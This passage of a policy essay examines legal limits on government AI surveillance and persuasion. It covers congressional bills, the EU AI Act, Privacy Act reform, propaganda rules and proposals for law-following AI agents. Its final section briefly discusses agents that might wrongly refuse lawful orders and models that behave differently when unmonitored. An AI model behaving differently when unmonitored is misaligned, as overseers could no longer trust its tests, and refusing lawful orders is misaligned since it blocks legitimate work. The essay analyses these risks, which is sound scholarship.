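
Congress could adopt the German test in a statute, but it would be hard to enforce in American courts. The people who challenged the German laws didn't have to prove that the police had analysed their data, whereas *Clapper* would require American plaintiffs to prove nearly that much. A rule on analysis would therefore need a section on what counts as an injury, like the one for surveillance suits in the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

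Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the American bill closest to the German approach. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer people's habits, movements, associations or routines, and it has another term for dossiers, watchlists and scores about identifiable people. Analysis of people inside the country would count as a high-consequence use of AI. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing after testing and legal review, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that the bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans.

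The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office describes a shorter bill that would ban three military uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance. A summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* says the ban covers monitoring people without an "individualized legal basis". That phrase would matter more than "mass surveillance", which has no settled meaning, because an agency scanning a whole city can't have a separate legal reason to monitor each resident.

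Slotkin's bill may become law as part of the annual defence bill. She told NOTUS in June that she expected it to be in the Senate committee's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. Her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) later credited the committee's bill with the first guardrails on the Pentagon's AI use, though she voted against the bill over the war in Iran. A Senate motion to move towards debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

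The wording of such a ban could easily make it useless. Representative Valerie Foushee sent the House Rules Committee an amendment that would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance "that would require a warrant". The Pentagon already needs a warrant for that surveillance, and it says it doesn't need one to buy phone location data, so under its reading the amendment wouldn't cover that data.

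Hegseth objects to all such limits because he thinks the military should have AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS. A vote in Congress would at least answer his complaint about Anthropic, since elected lawmakers would set the limit instead of a company. A larger problem is that Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills cover only the Pentagon, so they would bind the NSA but not ICE or the FBI, which are more likely to make a list of protesters. The Senate Intelligence Committee has passed a bill that covers more agencies, but the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes its AI provisions as transparency and accountability measures, not bans.

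### What the EU's AI Act would catch

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to ban particular uses of AI, but it might not stop either test case. It bans inferring someone's political opinions from biometric data, such as their face, but not from their posts. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, but that doesn't cover predicting who will attend a protest, because attending one isn't a crime.

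The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's choices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that makes honest arguments for a tariff isn't manipulative in this sense. One that hides its source might be, but it would be hard to prove that changing someone's opinion of a tariff significantly harmed them.

Military, defence and national security systems are exempt if governments use them exclusively for those purposes. Governments insisted on this because national security remains each member state's responsibility. A similar exemption in American law would cover many of the systems that raise the most concern. The word "exclusively" offers some protection, however, because an agency that also used a system for ordinary policing would lose the exemption.

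### Updating the Privacy Act

Amendments to the Privacy Act would apply to every federal agency, including the civilian ones that the military bills leave out. Bloch-Wehba's *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* (2026) calls for wider coverage and independent oversight. A public petition, Resistbot's *Pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, has only about 1,100 signatures, but its proposals are more specific. They would count anything an algorithm generates as a record, require a court order before one agency gets continuing bulk access to another's files, and create a privacy watchdog in the legislative branch.

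A new definition of "record" in the Privacy Act would settle whether an AI model's inference about a protester counts as a record. Congress would also have to change the definition of "system of records" so that agencies couldn't avoid the Act's rules by searching for traits instead of names. The president couldn't dismiss a watchdog that answered to Congress, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* the watchdog couldn't give agencies binding orders.

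Agencies would object that court orders would slow fraud detection. That objection is fair if a judge must approve each comparison of benefit records, but an exemption for narrow fraud checks would address most of it. None of the petition's demands would change the law enforcement exception, the one that would help ICE most. Congress could narrow that exception by requiring specific facts about each person in the file.

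Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 high-impact ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes regulating such uses through the courts that review agencies' decisions. Each system would have a dossier on its purpose, testing and versions. If an update changed the rule a system applied, the agency would need to go through a new public process. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their models. This approach suits benefit decisions, which people can challenge, but it would do little about a secret list of protesters, because nobody on the list receives a decision to appeal.

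### Limits on government persuasion

GAO already expects agencies to identify themselves, so a labelling law would add most by settling GAO's disagreement with the Justice Department over whether they must do so in purely factual messages. Congress could require any government chatbot to name its agency and say that it is an AI, even when it only gives facts. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be told they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

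Agencies would probably object that undercover investigators need false identities and that some people ignore health advice once they know it comes from the government. An exemption for authorised investigations would meet the first objection, though an agency could interpret it too broadly. The second is a reason to earn people's trust rather than hide the source. But labelling the chatbot as the government's may not make it much less persuasive. Requiring agencies to publish its instructions and samples of its conversations, with personal details removed, would do more because opponents could then answer its arguments.

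A permanent statute would remove the risk that Congress drops the propaganda rider from a spending bill. Senators Frank Lautenberg and Edward Kennedy proposed one in 2005, after the fake news reports, but it didn't pass. The rider's opponents have long objected to its vague wording, which would be harder to correct in a permanent law. The Pentagon's permanent ban doesn't define propaganda either.

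Making the propaganda ban permanent also wouldn't solve the enforcement problem, because GAO still couldn't punish anyone. A better statute would define covert propaganda and give each recipient a right to know the source. That would give people deceived by an agency a better chance of having standing to sue than they have now.

A ban on individually targeted persuasion would go further. The EU already restricts such targeting in online political advertising. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to target them with personal data, and may not profile people by sensitive traits such as political opinions. The rules exempt official information unless it is both designed and likely to influence a vote. A drawback is that Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU in 2025 rather than comply.

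Congress could impose a similar rule on federal agencies, because the First Amendment doesn't protect agencies from Congress. But the rule would be hard to draft, because a chatbot tailors every answer to the question, and some tailoring helps citizens, such as when an agency uses their records to tell them about a payment they are owed. A ban on tailored wording would also target the wrong thing, since tailoring seems to add little to a model's persuasiveness.

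Regulating whom an agency contacts would be better. A statute could forbid agencies from using personal data, voting records or political geography to choose who receives messages promoting a policy. That would stop a campaign aimed at undecided voters in six close districts, even if every message were lawful. An agency could still send the same persuasive chatbot to everyone in the country a week before an election. To prevent that, Congress would need to impose a quiet period before elections, with exceptions for emergencies and for answering citizens' questions.

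### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Most of these reforms depend on someone discovering a violation. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. The proposal is modeled on human employees, who remain responsible for obeying the law whatever their employer orders.

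The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest when governments use them. An illegal surveillance programme used to need many employees, any of whom might refuse to take part or report it, but an obedient AI agent would do all their work without objecting. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want the government to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that law is a more practical standard than morality because it comes from a few recognised sources and has established ways to settle disputes.

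Those ways of settling disputes are slow, but an agent has to answer at once. The table shows how it might respond to orders related to the two test cases.

| Order | State of the law | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as farmers and argue for a tariff | GAO and the Justice Department agree it is illegal | Refuse |
| Tell voters which candidate to support | The Hatch Act forbids officials to order it | Refuse |
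| List student borrowers likely to join a march, for the Education Department | Almost certainly breaks the Privacy Act | Refuse |
| Send factual messages that hide the agency's role | GAO and the Justice Department disagree | Depends on whose view it follows |
| Search bought phone locations for protesters | No court has decided whether this needs a warrant | Depends on whose view it follows |
| Argue for the tariff under the agency's name | Legal | Obey |

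The agent's actions therefore depend on whose interpretation of the law it follows. If it follows the agency's own lawyers, it will search the phone locations, because those lawyers have already approved buying such data. If it follows the AI company's lawyers, a private business will decide an open constitutional question for the whole government, which is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting to do. NSPM-11 might also require a supplier to get the government's approval before making the agent refuse such searches.

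A narrower rule would avoid much of this conflict. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders but may presume that other orders are lawful. An AI agent could do the same, and in doubtful cases require written approval from a named official before acting. Refusing clearly illegal orders would hardly interfere with elected government, since officials have no right to give them. But an agent's mistakes would spread further than a soldier's, because every copy of a model would wrongly refuse the same lawful order, possibly during an emergency.

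Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can reliably build law-following agents. A model might learn to obey the law during tests but behave differently when unmonitored. It might also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and an agent that understood the purpose would need the moral judgement that the proposal is meant to avoid. Hernandez Delgado recommends testing models for legal compliance and monitoring them after deployment.

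Law-following AI agents could help without obeying every law. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early essay on the subject, proposed compliance with a defined set of rules. For government agents, that set could start with the ban on covert propaganda, the Hatch Act and the Privacy Act's rule on political activity. All three are fairly clear in their central cases and weakly enforced today. An agency determined to break them could still split the task into pieces that look innocent or switch to an open-weight model that it had trained to obey its orders.
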